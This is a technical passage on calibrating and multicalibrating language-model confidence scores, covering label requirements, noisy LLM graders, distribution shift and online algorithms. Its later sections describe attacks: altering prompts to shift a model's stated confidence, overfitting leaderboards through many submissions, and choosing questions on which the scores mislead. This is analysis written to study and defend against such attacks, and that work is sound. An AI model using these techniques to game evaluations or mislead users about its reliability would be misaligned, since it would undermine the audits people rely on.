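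The proof that fewer labels cannot be enough uses about 1/ε kinds of case arranged in a row. Their true probabilities rise in steps along the row, and a hidden choice moves each one up or down by about ε. Combinations of the groups can approximate "every case before this point" for any point in the row. Because the probabilities only rise, a score that gives neighbouring kinds the same value will be too high up to some point and too low after it, and the error will show up in some group. The score must therefore follow the true probabilities closely enough to reveal the hidden choices. Detecting a shift of size ε requires about 1/ε² labels for each of the roughly 1/ε kinds, so the total is about 1/ε³ labels.

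This argument needs few groups, but their number must grow, at least slowly, as ε shrinks. If the number of groups is fixed, the rate returns to 1/ε². Three groups divide all answers into at most eight kinds, according to which groups each answer belongs to, and a developer can measure the accuracy of each kind. With 77 groups there could be up to 2⁷⁷ kinds, so this method is of little practical use unless most combinations never occur.

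Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, give the combined rate for a class of |*G*| groups as log|*G*|/ε² + 1/ε³, so the requirement grows only logarithmically with the number of groups. They also establish the rate for calibrated multiaccuracy, the weaker combination of overall calibration and multiaccuracy. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors, so its numbers show how fast the requirements grow, not how much an actual audit would need.

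| Standard | Growth | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calibration | 1/ε² | 400 | 10,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, random scores | 1/ε^2.5 | 1,789 | 100,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, fixed scores | 1/ε^2.67 | 2,947 | 215,443 |
| Multicalibration | 1/ε³ | 8,000 | 1,000,000 |

The weaker standard needs fewer labels than full multicalibration but more than ordinary calibration. It needs the fewest when the program may draw the score at random each time, so the same answer could receive 0.6 on one occasion and 0.7 on another. Users would probably find that strange in a confidence report. Full multicalibration has no such trade-off, because *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) shows that fixed scores can reach the best rate.

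The original algorithm's guarantee, converted to the same measure of error, required about 1/ε⁷ labels. Newer methods reach 1/ε³, but those with the best dependence on the class go through every group. Okoroafor shows that a developer who can only call a learning program needs about *d*/ε³ labels when the class is rich enough, where *d* is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the groups can divide in every possible way. A developer with unlimited computation needs about 1/ε³ + *d*/ε². When *d* is 1/ε², limited computation raises the requirement by a factor of about 1/ε, or 20 for an error of 0.05.

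All these rates assume the hardest possible data and questions drawn at random from one population. Real groups may be much easier, as the good results on biographies suggest, but questions that arrive in an order chosen by an adversary can be harder. Given these rates, a developer who promises a very small error over a rich class should be able to show a very large set of labels.

### When the grader is wrong

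So far we have assumed that every label is correct. But a hurried person or another language model often grades text answers, and the usual audit measures agreement with that grader.

In the earlier example, the academic citations have a score of 0.8, but only 65% are real. Suppose a grader accepts every real citation and also half of the invented ones, because they look plausible. The grader will mark 65% + 0.5 × 35% = 82.5% of the citations as correct. The audit will then report that the score is 2.5 points too low, when it is really 15 points too high. A developer who corrects the score with these labels will raise it to 0.825, which matches the grader's labels but is further from the true rate of 65%.

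Hanada and Futami (2026) analyse this kind of error in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*. If a grader accepts a fraction *a* of wrong answers and *b* of correct ones, a cell with true accuracy *p* will appear to have accuracy *a* + (*b* − *a*)*p*. More labels make the estimate more precise but don't remove this bias. A majority vote may not help either. For example, if three independent graders each accept half of the invented citations, their majority vote will also accept half.

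If the auditor knows *a* and *b*, the remedy is simple. Replace each label *A*, which is 1 or 0, with

(*A* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*).

For the citations, *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 1, so an acceptance counts as 1 and a rejection as −1. The average is 0.825 − 0.175 = 0.65, the true accuracy. The corrected labels vary more, so by Hoeffding's inequality the auditor needs 1/(*b* − *a*)² times as many. Here that is four times as many, or about 8,270 in each of the 770 cells.

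Finding *a* and *b* is harder. When a language model does the grading, people can check a sample of its verdicts, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. The errors may well lean one way. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found that models judging whether documents were relevant to a search overrated them much more often than they underrated them. The models' confidence was hardly higher when they were right than when they were wrong, so discarding low-confidence verdicts would not solve the problem.

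A grader's error rates measured on one set of answers may also be wrong for another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that applying one correction to two models can make the worse model look better, with high apparent confidence. The same problem arises when one correction is applied to different groups of questions. Suppose the grader is perfect on state capitals, where 95% of answers are correct, and has the weakness described above on citations. Over both groups together, it accepts about 44% of wrong answers. Correcting with that single figure gives 91% for capitals and 69% for citations, so each is still four points off. An auditor who wants a guarantee for every group therefore needs at least enough reliable labels from each one to estimate the grader's error rates there. Even that is not enough if those rates vary with the confidence score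 within a group, since Hanada and Futami's correction assumes they do not.

### Weak labels, and claims nobody can check

Sometimes the auditor has incomplete information instead of wrong labels. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, show how to audit and correct a score in several such situations. In one of them, the auditor has a sample of answers known to be correct, a large unlabelled sample, and an estimate π of the overall accuracy. The bias of a group *g* is then

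E[*g*(*x*)(*y* − *f*(*x*))] = π · E[*g*(*x*) | correct] − E[*g*(*x*)*f*(*x*)].

The first term on the right can be calculated from the correct answers alone, and the second can be calculated without labels. In the capitals and citations example, π is 0.8 and 325 of the 800 correct answers are citations, so the first term is 0.8 × 325/800 = 0.325. Citations are half of all answers and have a score of 0.8, so the second term is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The difference is −0.075, which is the 15-point error multiplied by the citations' share of all answers. The same formula works for a single range of scores, and the sampling error again depends on the number of groups only through its logarithm.

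In experiments on real data, estimates from weak labels could track those from full labels, and corrections based on weak labels could improve calibration. The method suits text because confirming a true claim is often easier than refuting a false one. But the confirmed answers must be typical of all correct answers. If a library catalogue lists only half of the real citations, the estimated accuracy for citations falls from 65% to 41%, and an auditor would wrongly conclude that the score is far too high.

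They also consider the case where the auditor has no labelled answers, only two unlabelled samples that contain different, known proportions of correct answers. The correct answers must be of the same kind in both samples, and so must the wrong ones. Samples from two language models with different accuracies would rarely meet this condition, because the models tend to fail on different questions.

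All these methods depend on some outside knowledge of the truth. When nobody can check a claim, the auditor might have only graders' opinions. The auditor cannot work out a single grader's error rate from that grader's opinions alone. If a grader accepts 82.5% of answers, the grader could be perfect and the accuracy 82.5%, or the grader could be lenient and the accuracy 65%. Hanada and Futami show that two graders can be enough if the auditor divides the answers into a high-scoring half and a low-scoring half. In each half, the auditor measures how often the first grader accepts an answer, how often the second does and how often both do. That gives six equations for six unknowns, which are two error rates for each grader and the accuracy in each half.

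The solution requires the two halves to differ in accuracy, both graders to do better than chance, and the graders' mistakes to be independent given whether each claim is true. With language models, the independence requirement is the most likely to fail. Two models that learned the same popular misconception will accept the same false claims, and their agreement will enter the equations as evidence that the claims are true.

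Without such assumptions, an auditor can give only a range. Suppose that 20% of the answers scored 0.8 cannot be checked, and that 80% of the others are correct. The accuracy of all the answers scored 0.8 could then be anything from 64% to 84%. Calibration on the claims that people can check is evidence about the rest only if there is some reason to think the two groups are alike.

### Reusing the audit's labels

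Reusing labels can hide errors in the scores, even if every label is correct. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a score that was fixed before anyone saw the labels. If the auditor reports the measured accuracy of every cell, the developer can set each score to the reported value, and a second audit with the same labels will find no error. But in a cell with 25 labels and a true accuracy of 80%, the reported value is typically off by 8 points, so the new score would be too.

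*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies how quickly this happens on leaderboards. If a leaderboard tracks only the best result on a single measure, the test set has to grow with the logarithm of the number of submissions *k*. If users can choose how to weight several measures, many more submissions can rank first under some weighting, and each one reveals a little more about the hidden answers. Once the number of measures reaches a modest multiple of log *k*, the test set has to grow as √*k*. For 10,000 submissions, log *k* is about 9 and √*k* is 100. The theorem is about leaderboards, but a multicalibration audit that publishes an error for each of many groups also gives detailed feedback, so the same problem seems to apply.

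They also attacked four benchmarks for language models. The attack submits many programs that choose at random between two models for each question, then combines the programs that appeared to do well. When the leaderboard gave feedback on separate tasks, the attacker came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 95% of trials. This fell to 49% when the leaderboard revealed only new records on a single overall score. The attack took 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others.

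The evidence about ordinary developers, as opposed to attackers, is more reassuring. Allouah and Duchi cite an analysis of more than a hundred machine-learning competitions that found little serious overfitting from repeated use of a leaderboard. But those leaderboards gave a single score, and a company that must pass an audit before it can sell a model has a stronger motive to tune its scores to the test.

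The safest remedy is to label new answers for every audit. Limiting the feedback requires fewer labels. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes releasing only the decision to accept or reject each new version and allowing for every possible history of decisions. In the audit above, twenty pass-or-fail verdicts have at most 2²⁰ possible histories. Including that number in the union bound raises the requirement from 2,067 labels per cell to about 4,840, whereas twenty separate sets of labels would take more than 41,000 per cell. The smaller requirement holds only if the developer learns nothing except the verdicts, so the auditor could not tell the developer which group had failed.

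## Where the guarantee fails when someone chooses the questions

Even an audit with fresh, correct labels covers only questions like those in its sample. The guarantees described so far assume that the calibration data and the user's later questions are random samples from the same population. In practice, people choose what to ask, most of them innocently, because a nurse and a tax lawyer need to know different things. But someone may deliberately choose questions on which the confidence score is misleading, for example to discredit a rival's product or to get a false claim past a reader who checks only low-confidence answers.

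### Choosing a group after checking the answers

Suppose 1,000 answers have a score of 0.8 and 800 of them are correct. The 200 wrong answers form a group with an accuracy of 0%, 80 percentage points below the score. A critic could also combine 100 wrong answers with 100 right ones to get a group with an accuracy of 50%.

Only perfect predictions could pass on such groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore allow only groups whose members someone could have identified in advance. Detommaso and colleagues also let the rules use information about the user, such as whether they are a doctor, as long as it is available when a program scores the answer.

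A rule meets this requirement if someone could have applied it in advance, even if they only thought of it later. For example, a critic may notice after an audit that most of the wrong answers concern Portuguese case law. This complaint is legitimate because anyone could have recognised those questions in advance. However, a critic who tries enough rules will find one that selects unusually many wrong answers by chance. If a million rules each select 100 of the 1,000 answers at random, the worst group will typically have an accuracy of only about 60%.

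Testing the rules on new answers can distinguish luck from a real weakness. The lucky rule will select new answers that are right about 80% of the time, while the errors on Portuguese case law will appear again. A rule that lists the 200 wrong answers will select none of the new answers.

The requirement protects users only if the person choosing the questions has no better information than the program that assigns the groups. Someone who has asked the model the 1,000 questions and looked up the correct answers knows which 200 it gets wrong. If the model repeats its answers, this person can give a colleague only those 200 questions. The colleague will see 80% confidence and a wrong answer every time, and won't be able to tell from the questions that anything is amiss. The score is still multicalibrated for the original population, but the colleague's questions are not a random sample from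 it.

### Groups missing from the list

Confidence scores can mislead users on questions from a group the developer left out, even if nobody has checked the answers in advance. In the following invented example, every answer has a score of 0.8, and the developer's list contains three subjects.

| Subject | Older topics | Correct | Recent topics | Correct | Accuracy for the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
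| History | 300 | 270 | 100 | 50 | 80% |
| Chemistry | 320 | 304 | 80 | 16 | 80% |
| Geography | 200 | 176 | 200 | 144 | 80% |

The score is exactly calibrated within each subject, so it is multicalibrated for this list with a tolerance of zero. But only 55% of answers on recent topics (210 of 380) are correct, compared with 91% on older topics. In recent chemistry, accuracy is 20%, 60 points below the score. A journalist who asks mainly about recent events would be badly misled. Dividing chemistry into organic and inorganic would not reveal this error if recent questions were equally common and equally hard in both.

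Calibration over all the answers does limit how bad a missing group can be, provided that the group is large. If a group contains a fraction *s* of the answers with score *p*, its accuracy at that score must be at least

1 − (1 − *p*)/*s*,

because it cannot contain more wrong answers than there are in total. With a score of 0.8, a group that contains half of the answers must be at least 60% correct, but a group that contains a fifth of them can be wrong every time. Higher scores give more protection. Among answers scored 0.99, only a group with 1% of them or less can be entirely wrong.

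The obvious remedy is to add more groups, and "recent topics" is easy to add once somebody has thought of it. The method of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar can look for regions that nobody has thought of, and it can also correct the scores there. If the estimated error δ̂ at an input is negative, the corrected score is

*f*(1 − tanh(*a*|δ̂|)),

where *f* is the original score and *a* is a constant fitted on validation data. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so the corrected score can't fall below zero. If δ̂ is positive, the score moves towards 1 by the same rule. In regions with large systematic errors, this correction reduced calibration error where isotonic regression and temperature scaling, which use only the score, were less effective.

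This kind of search is still a weak defence against someone looking for a single bad region. In a test on artificial data with smoothly varying errors, the method did worst when the errors were small and changed direction over short distances. It would probably also miss a region with only a few labelled answers.

Other groups cannot go on the list because the auditor lacks the information that defines them. A pharmacist who knows that a manufacturer changed a recommended dose last month can pick out questions where the model's answers are out of date, but an auditor who has only the text cannot. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) divides the differences between two populations of text into a part that researchers can observe and a part due to unrecorded variables. Standard adjustments address only the observable part.

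Their remedy is to calculate how badly a model could perform in the new population if the unrecorded variables had a given strength. Any labels from the new population help to estimate that strength. In their experiments, training with these worst-case bounds gave better results on new populations than the standard adjustments did. For a confidence report, the equivalent would be a range of possible accuracies instead of a single number. The range would better reflect what the auditor doesn't know, but its width would depend on an assumption that the auditor cannot confirm from the text alone.

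### Rare groups

Adding a group to the list helps little if the group is rare, because Detommaso and colleagues use a definition that divides the tolerance by the group's share of the data. The table shows the typical gap between score and accuracy (the square root of the average squared gap) that a tolerance of 0.001 allows. The last column assumes every answer in the group has a score of 0.8.

| Group's share of the data | Typical gap allowed | Lowest accuracy allowed at 0.8 |
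|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.045 | 75.5% |
| 10% | 0.10 | 70% |
| 1% | 0.32 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0% |

An adversary who asks questions only from a group that makes up 1% of the data therefore removes most of the user's protection. If the group makes up 0.1%, no score could fail the test, because the gap between confidence and accuracy can never exceed 1. Such a group may still matter to many people, since a service that answers ten million questions a day would get 10,000 of them from it.

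Other versions of the guarantee weaken in the same way. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* proves that if a corrected judge gives the same side at least even odds of being preferred throughout a group, people prefer that side at least half of the time, minus an error term divided by the group's share of the data. If the error term is 0.01, the guaranteed minimum is 48% for a group with half of the data, 40% for one with a tenth, and zero for one with a fiftieth.

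A developer could choose a smaller tolerance. To limit the typical gap to 5 points in a group with 0.1% of the data, the developer would need a tolerance of 0.0000025, 400 times smaller than the one in the table. As the previous section explained, a random sample contains very few labelled answers from such a group. The developer can deliberately collect extra labels for groups that matter, such as questions about overdoses, but not for every rare group.

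Another option is to combine rare groups. Suppose that 100 separate groups each contain 0.1% of the data, and that the score is 30 points too high in all of them. Each group would pass on its own. Together they contain 10% of the data, and their average squared gap of 0.09 is nine times the limit for a group of that size. In Liu and Wu's study of biographies, the group of people with few Wikidata properties similarly combined many people too obscure to form groups of their own. Combining groups fails if the score is too high in some and too low in others, because the errors cancel out.

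### A different mix of questions

Asking questions from only one group is an extreme change in the mix of questions. Milder changes happen whenever a model gains new users. *Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern et al., 2022) shows that multicalibration protects against many of these changes, even if the developer doesn't know the new mix in advance.

Their paper is about drawing conclusions for one population from data on another. For example, researchers may have patient records from a single hospital but want to estimate the average result of a treatment at other hospitals. The usual method is propensity scoring. The researchers combine equally large samples from the old population (the source) and the new one (the target), and estimate the probability *e*(*x*) that a case with features *x* came from the source. They then give each labelled case from the source the weight

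*w*(*x*) = (1 − *e*(*x*)) / *e*(*x*).

If a kind of case is three times as common in the target as in the source, *e*(*x*) is 0.25 and the weight is 3. The weighted average of the source outcomes then estimates the average outcome in the target. Each new hospital requires a new sample and new weights.

Kim and colleagues instead fit one predictor to the labelled source data and average its predictions over unlabelled cases from any target. They call the predictor universally adaptable if, for every target, its error is at most slightly larger than that of propensity scoring with the best weights in a chosen class.

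Multicalibration provides this property because of a simple identity. As long as cases with the same features *x* have the same chance of a positive outcome in both populations,

E_target[*y* − *f*(*x*)] = E_source[*w*(*x*)(*y* − *f*(*x*))].

The left side is the average error of the score *f* in the new population. The right side has the same form as the condition for multiaccuracy, with the weight *w* in place of a group. If the class of functions the developer used includes *w*, the right side is already small. If it includes only an approximation to *w*, the error increases by at most the average difference between *w* and the approximation, because *y* − *f*(*x*) lies between −1 and 1.

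In the original data, state capitals and academic citations each made up half of the answers, with accuracies of 95% and 65%. If a new group of users asks for citations 90% of the time, the weights are 1.8 for citations and 0.2 for capitals, and the overall accuracy falls to 0.9 × 65% + 0.1 × 95% = 68%. A score of 0.8 for every answer was perfectly calibrated on the old mix but is 12 points too high on the new one. Scores of 0.65 for citations and 0.95 for capitals average 68% on the new mix, and they would be correct on average for any other mix of the two.

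The guarantee therefore holds when the weights depend only on features that the group class captures. In the example with three subjects, the score of 0.8 stays correct for any mix of history, chemistry and geography, as long as the share of recent topics within each subject doesn't change. If users start to ask only about recent topics, the weights depend on recency, which the list of subjects doesn't capture. The guarantee also cannot cover kinds of questions that never appeared in the source, because no weighting of the source data can represent them.

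Large weights weaken the guarantee too. If users ask only questions from a group that makes up 1% of the source data, that group gets a weight of 100, which multiplies its permitted error by 100.

Kim and colleagues need only multiaccuracy for their main result because they want to estimate an average, but someone reading a confidence report wants each score to be right. If users in the earlier history and chemistry example switch to asking only about chemistry, the average score of 0.7 is still correct, but an answer scored 0.8 is right only 70% of the time. With full multicalibration, the same identity applies separately to the answers at each score, so both the average and the calibration carry over.

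*HappyMap* (2023) extends the result to making predictions and measuring their uncertainty in a new population. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) also extends it, giving conditions under which multicalibration itself carries over to a new population. It cites studies in which multicalibrated predictors did at least as well as propensity scoring, and often better, both overall and within subgroups.

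*Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs* (Linder, Leeper and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to measurement with language models. Prevalence is the share of a population that belongs to some category, such as patients who have a disease. The proportion of a model's answers that are correct is also a prevalence. The standard approach is to measure the error rates of a test or classifier once and then use them to correct its results. The paper shows that this correction fails when the mix of cases changes, because the error rates are averages over the old mix.

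The lenient grader from the previous section accepts half of the invented citations but makes no mistakes on capitals. A single correction for its overall error rate gives the right accuracy, 80%, on the original mix of questions. The same correction gives 71% instead of 68% when 90% of the questions are about citations, and 69% instead of 65% when all of them are. The error grows as the mix moves further from the original. A score calibrated separately on capitals and citations would give the right accuracy in all three cases.

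Linder and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation, where the bias of the standard methods grew with the size of the change while the bias of the multicalibrated estimate stayed close to zero. In their tests on real data, multicalibration also substantially reduced the bias in estimating employment in different US states from census surveys and in classifying political texts from four countries with a language model.

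These results are encouraging for an organisation that wants to know how many errors to expect from its own mix of questions. But Linder and colleagues add that the calibration data should cover the main features on which the populations may differ. For a survey, these might be age, education and region. The developer of a general-purpose model would find it much harder to identify the relevant features.

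### When accuracy within a group changes

The identity behind these results assumes that answers with the same features are as likely to be correct in the new population as in the old one. Elections can break this assumption. Suppose a model names the holders of political offices with a score of 0.9, and 90% of its answers are correct. If elections then replace 30% of the people it correctly named, its accuracy falls to 63%. Reweighting the old data could not have predicted this drop, because those answers were still correct when someone labelled them.

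The effect on accuracy can differ from one score to another. Suppose accuracy in some group falls from 80% to 50%, but the right answers still resemble the old right answers and the wrong ones the old wrong ones. The group's odds of a correct answer fall from 4:1 to 1:1, and the odds at every score fall by the same factor of four. Answers scored 0.9 used to have odds of 9:1 and now have odds of 2.25:1, so their accuracy falls from 90% to 69%. The accuracy of answers scored 0.6 falls from 60% to 27%.

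*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) tested changes of this kind on records about people, such as income data. When the share of positive outcomes changed after training, the difference in bias between groups grew for every method compared. The paper explains that the error in a score calibrated to the old share depends on how far the share has moved, so groups whose shares move by different amounts end up with different errors.

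Whether a change affects the mix or the accuracy within a group depends on how much the features record. If they include the date, questions asked after the election are a kind of question missing from the calibration data. If they include the full text of the question and answer, and the facts do not change, each answer stays right or wrong, so every change is a change in the mix. Even the person who passes on only the model's 200 wrong answers changes the mix by giving each wrong answer a weight of 5 and each right answer a weight of 0. The identity still holds, but it is useless here because calculating the weights requires knowing which answers are wrong.

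*Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) handles changes in accuracy by letting groups depend on the outcome as well as the input. To cover a new population, the group class must include the ratio between the new and old probabilities of each combination of input and outcome. The paper proves that adjusting a score that is approximately multicalibrated for such a class can hardly improve it in any new population the class covers.

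However, such a class has to be narrow, because any score above zero would fail if the class included the group of all wrong answers. By the same reweighting argument as before, the condition amounts to calibration in each of the new populations. A developer could meet it for a few known populations by collecting labels from each, but not for a population that an adversary has not yet invented.

Confidence methods for language models can fail when the test questions differ from the calibration data. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested methods based on agreement between sampled answers, using one set of languages or tasks for calibration and another for testing. According to the paper, its formal guarantee no longer applies in such tests. When the languages changed, its method still had a lower expected calibration error than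 raw token probabilities (0.08 versus 0.14).

Another version of the method, which also used token probabilities, was well calibrated on questions like those in its calibration data but did worse than the raw token probabilities when the mathematics problems changed. The paper suggests that the relationship between token probability and agreement varies between data sets. Neither version was multicalibrated, but a correction by group could also fail when the questions change. In Fedorova and colleagues' experiments, a correction fitted on PopQA made Qwen3-8B's confidence scores worse on MMLU.

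A developer can detect a large change with few labels. If accuracy has fallen from 90% to 63%, the accuracy measured on 100 fresh answers will typically be within about 5 points of 63%, which is close enough to reveal the drop. But someone has to think of checking that group, and until then users will rely on the old scores.

### Inputs altered to change the stated confidence

An adversary can also alter a question, or the instructions that come with it, to change the confidence the model states. Obadinma and Zhu (2025) measured the effect of such alterations in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*. Their main tests used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, with smaller tests on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o. The questions covered medicine, common misconceptions and general knowledge that requires some reasoning.

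The alterations, which were meant to lower stated confidence, reduced the average by up to 30%. The share of questions affected ranged from less than 5% to 85%, depending on the model, the questions and how the prompt asked for confidence. When an alteration worked, confidence fell by about 20 points on average. Confidence seldom fell by more than 50%. Prompts that already produced lower confidence were the most vulnerable. For the two larger models, average confidence fell by 4 to 7 points overall and by 11 to 14 points on the affected questions.

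Alterations designed only to cause wrong answers changed average confidence by at most 5%. Xia and colleagues' encouraging results on harmless rewording are therefore a poor guide to alterations that target confidence. Most of the common defences Obadinma and Zhu tried did not help, and some made the problem worse.

Post-processing does not reliably remove these effects, because it uses the stated confidence as its input. Suppose a correction changes a stated confidence of 0.9 to 0.8, and one of 0.7 to 0.55, because those were the accuracies in the calibration data. An adversary alters a question so that the model gives the same answer but states 0.7 instead of 0.9. The user then sees 0.55, the accuracy of ordinary answers with a stated confidence of 0.7, for an answer of a kind that is right 80% of the time.

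A lower score can be appropriate, though. The alterations often changed the answers too, in some tests more than half of them, and confidence should fall if the new answers are wrong more often. The size of the drop therefore measures how far an adversary can move the score, not how miscalibrated it becomes. To measure miscalibration, an auditor would have to label the answers to altered questions as right or wrong and compare their accuracy with their scores.

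Lowering confidence can make users reject good answers or check them needlessly. Raising confidence in a false answer would usually be more dangerous, but the study was not designed to do that, so its figures don't measure how easy it would be. All four models are old, and current ones may respond differently.

Detommaso and colleagues designed their guarantees for prompts from the same distribution as the calibration set, and warn that the guarantees "do not hold for adversarially generated prompts". A developer can add altered prompts to the calibration data and make each recognisable kind of alteration a group. This protects users against alterations the developer has already seen, but an adversary can respond with new ones. The developer would therefore have to keep correcting the confidence score as new outcomes arrive.

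## Guarantees for questions that arrive in an adversarial order

A program that keeps correcting its confidence scores as outcomes arrive can keep them calibrated even if an adversary picks every question. To do this, it must receive feedback after each answer on whether that answer was right, and it must choose its scores partly at random.

### Why the forecaster has to randomise

*Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* (Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual rules as a series of rounds, each with four steps when applied to confidence reports.

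1. The adversary, who knows everything that happened in earlier rounds, picks a question, and the model answers it.
2. The forecaster, which is the program that scores the answers, assigns a probability to each score it might report.
3. It draws one of these scores at random and reports it.
4. Someone reveals whether the answer was right.

The adversary may know the probabilities in step 2, but not the result of the draw.

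Suppose the forecaster does not randomise, and the adversary has pairs of questions that look alike to the forecaster, one of which the model answers correctly and the other wrongly. The adversary can work out each score in advance. If the score is below 0.5, the adversary asks the question the model gets right, and otherwise it asks the other one. Every answer scored below 0.5 is then right and every other answer is wrong, so the ECE is at least 0.5 however the forecaster adjusts. Foster and Vohra conclude in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that the adversary, which they call Nature, can defeat any forecaster that may not randomise.

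Now suppose the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 0.49 and 0.51. The adversary has to pick the question before the toss, so it can no longer match right answers with low scores. If half of the answers are right, about half will be right at each score, and both scores will be off by only about 0.01. If the adversary asks more questions that the model gets right, accuracy rises at both scores and the forecaster can raise them.

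Foster and Vohra proved that a randomising forecaster can guarantee calibration against every adversary. *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) gives a short proof, which first assumes that the forecaster knows the adversary's strategy, including the probabilities of any random choices. The forecaster can then calculate the chance that the next answer will be right and report it, rounded to the nearest of *N* evenly spaced scores. Rounding causes an error of at most 1/(2*N*). After *T* questions, chance adds at most ½√(*N*/*T*) on average. When *T* = *N*³, this is also 1/(2*N*), so the expected calibration error is at most 1/*N*.

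The minimax theorem of game theory shows that the forecaster does not need to know the adversary's strategy. In a finite game where the players may randomise, if the forecaster has a good reply to every strategy of the adversary, then the forecaster also has a single randomised strategy that is good against all of them. Many people found it hard to believe that a forecaster could succeed without knowing the adversary's strategy. According to Hart, several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper without review because the result "cannot be true", and the paper was published seven years after its first version.

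A more lenient test can make randomising unnecessary. In *Faster online calibration without randomization* (2022), the forecaster reports two nearby scores, and the test counts only the better one.

### An algorithm for many groups

Hart's proof shows that a good strategy exists but does not construct one. *Online Multivalid Learning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) turns the same idea into a practical algorithm for multicalibration. The algorithm divides the scores into *n* equal ranges, called buckets. For each group and bucket, it stores a running total *V* of outcome minus score over past answers. A positive total means the scores have been too low.

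When a question arrives, the algorithm finds the groups that contain it and calculates for each bucket *i*

*C*ᵢ = Σ (exp(η*V*) − exp(−η*V*)), summed over those groups,

where η is a small constant. The exponentials give the most weight to the worst totals. If *C*ᵢ is positive in every bucket, the algorithm reports 1, and if it is negative in every bucket, it reports 0. Otherwise there are two neighbouring buckets where *C* has opposite signs or is zero. The algorithm chooses at random between two scores, one just below their shared boundary and one on it, with probabilities that make the average of *C* zero.

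For example, suppose *C* is 3 for scores from 0.6 to 0.7 and −1 for scores from 0.7 to 0.8. The algorithm reports a score just under 0.7 with probability 1/4 and 0.7 with probability 3/4, since 3 × 1/4 − 1 × 3/4 = 0. The two scores can be so close that a user would not notice the difference.

To see why the errors stay small, let *L* be the sum of exp(η*V*) + exp(−η*V*) over all groups and buckets. Reporting a score *p* from bucket *i* raises *L* on average by at most

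η(*y* − *p*)*C*ᵢ + 2η²*L*,

where *y* is the outcome. The first term nearly vanishes whether the answer is right or wrong, because the average of *C* is zero and the two possible scores are almost equal. (If every *C* is positive and the score is 1, the first term cannot be positive, because *y* is at most 1. The same argument works for a score of 0.) Each round therefore multiplies *L* by at most about 1 + 2η² on average. With |*G*| groups, *L* starts at 2|*G*|*n*, so after *T* rounds its expected value is at most about 2|*G*|*n* · exp(2η²*T*). No total can exceed ln(*L*)/η in size, and the best choice of η gives

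expected size of the largest total ≤ about 2√(2*T* ln(2|*G*|*n*)).

The bound grows with the square root of the number of questions, so the average error per question shrinks as questions accumulate. With the 77 groups of the biography study, ten buckets and a million questions, the bound is about 7,700. This allows a gap of 7.7 percentage points in a cell with a tenth of the answers, and any gap at all in a cell with fewer than 7,700 answers. Rare groups remain weakly protected here too. The number of groups has little effect on the bound, but for each question the algorithm has to go through every group that contains it.

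### The best possible rate

The bound above limits each bucket separately. A stricter measure adds up the absolute values of a group's running totals across all the scores used, then takes the largest sum among the groups. By Hart's argument, a forecaster that knows the true probabilities and rounds them can keep this sum to about *T*^(2/3) in every group. Algorithms from 2025 reach the same rate, up to logarithmic factors, without access to those probabilities.

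*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026), first posted in January, proves that no algorithm can do better in general. In the hard case it constructs, the forecaster can read the true probability *x* off each question. These probabilities cycle through about *T*^(1/3) evenly spaced values between 1/4 and 3/4, and the outcomes are random. There are three groups, which do not overlap and which depend on the reported score as well as the question:

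- scores that exceed *x* by at least a margin η
- scores that fall short of *x* by at least η
- scores within η of *x*.

Here η is a small multiple of *T*^(−1/3). For a million questions, there are about 100 probabilities, each occurring about 10,000 times. If the forecaster always reports *x*, the number of right answers at each score will typically differ from its expected value by about 40. Over 100 scores, these differences add up to about 4,000 in the third group, which is on the order of *T*^(2/3) = 10,000.

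A forecaster could try to offset these misses. If the answers scored 0.70 have been right too often, it could give that score to some answers whose true probability is 0.65, which lowers the accuracy at that score. But every such answer falls in the first group and adds at least η to that group's expected error. Doing this for a fixed share of the questions adds about η*T* to the error, which is again of order *T*^(2/3).

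Ordinary calibration has no groups to expose errors that cancel out, and a 2025 algorithm uses this cancellation to reach a rate slightly below *T*^(2/3). Multicalibration is therefore strictly harder, even with three groups. The best rate for ordinary calibration is still unknown, but it is at least *T*^0.54389.

If groups may depend only on the question, the rate for any fixed number of groups is the same as for ordinary calibration, because a forecaster can run a separate copy of an ordinary calibration algorithm for each combination of groups that a question can belong to. But *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* also constructs a family of about (log *T*)³ question-based groups for which the rate is again *T*^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. The best rate for families that grow more slowly is an open problem.

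Dividing by *T* turns these totals into average errors. The table ignores constants and logarithmic factors.

| Questions | Unchanging random outcomes, no groups | Ordinary calibration, lower limit | Multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| 1 million | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| 1 billion | 0.00003 | 0.00008 | 0.001 |

Reaching an average error of ε thus takes about 1/ε³ questions, the same worst-case rate as learning from a fixed data set. An adversary makes ordinary calibration harder but does not worsen this rate for multicalibration. Even an adversary who chooses questions and outcomes without reacting to the forecaster can produce the hard case above.

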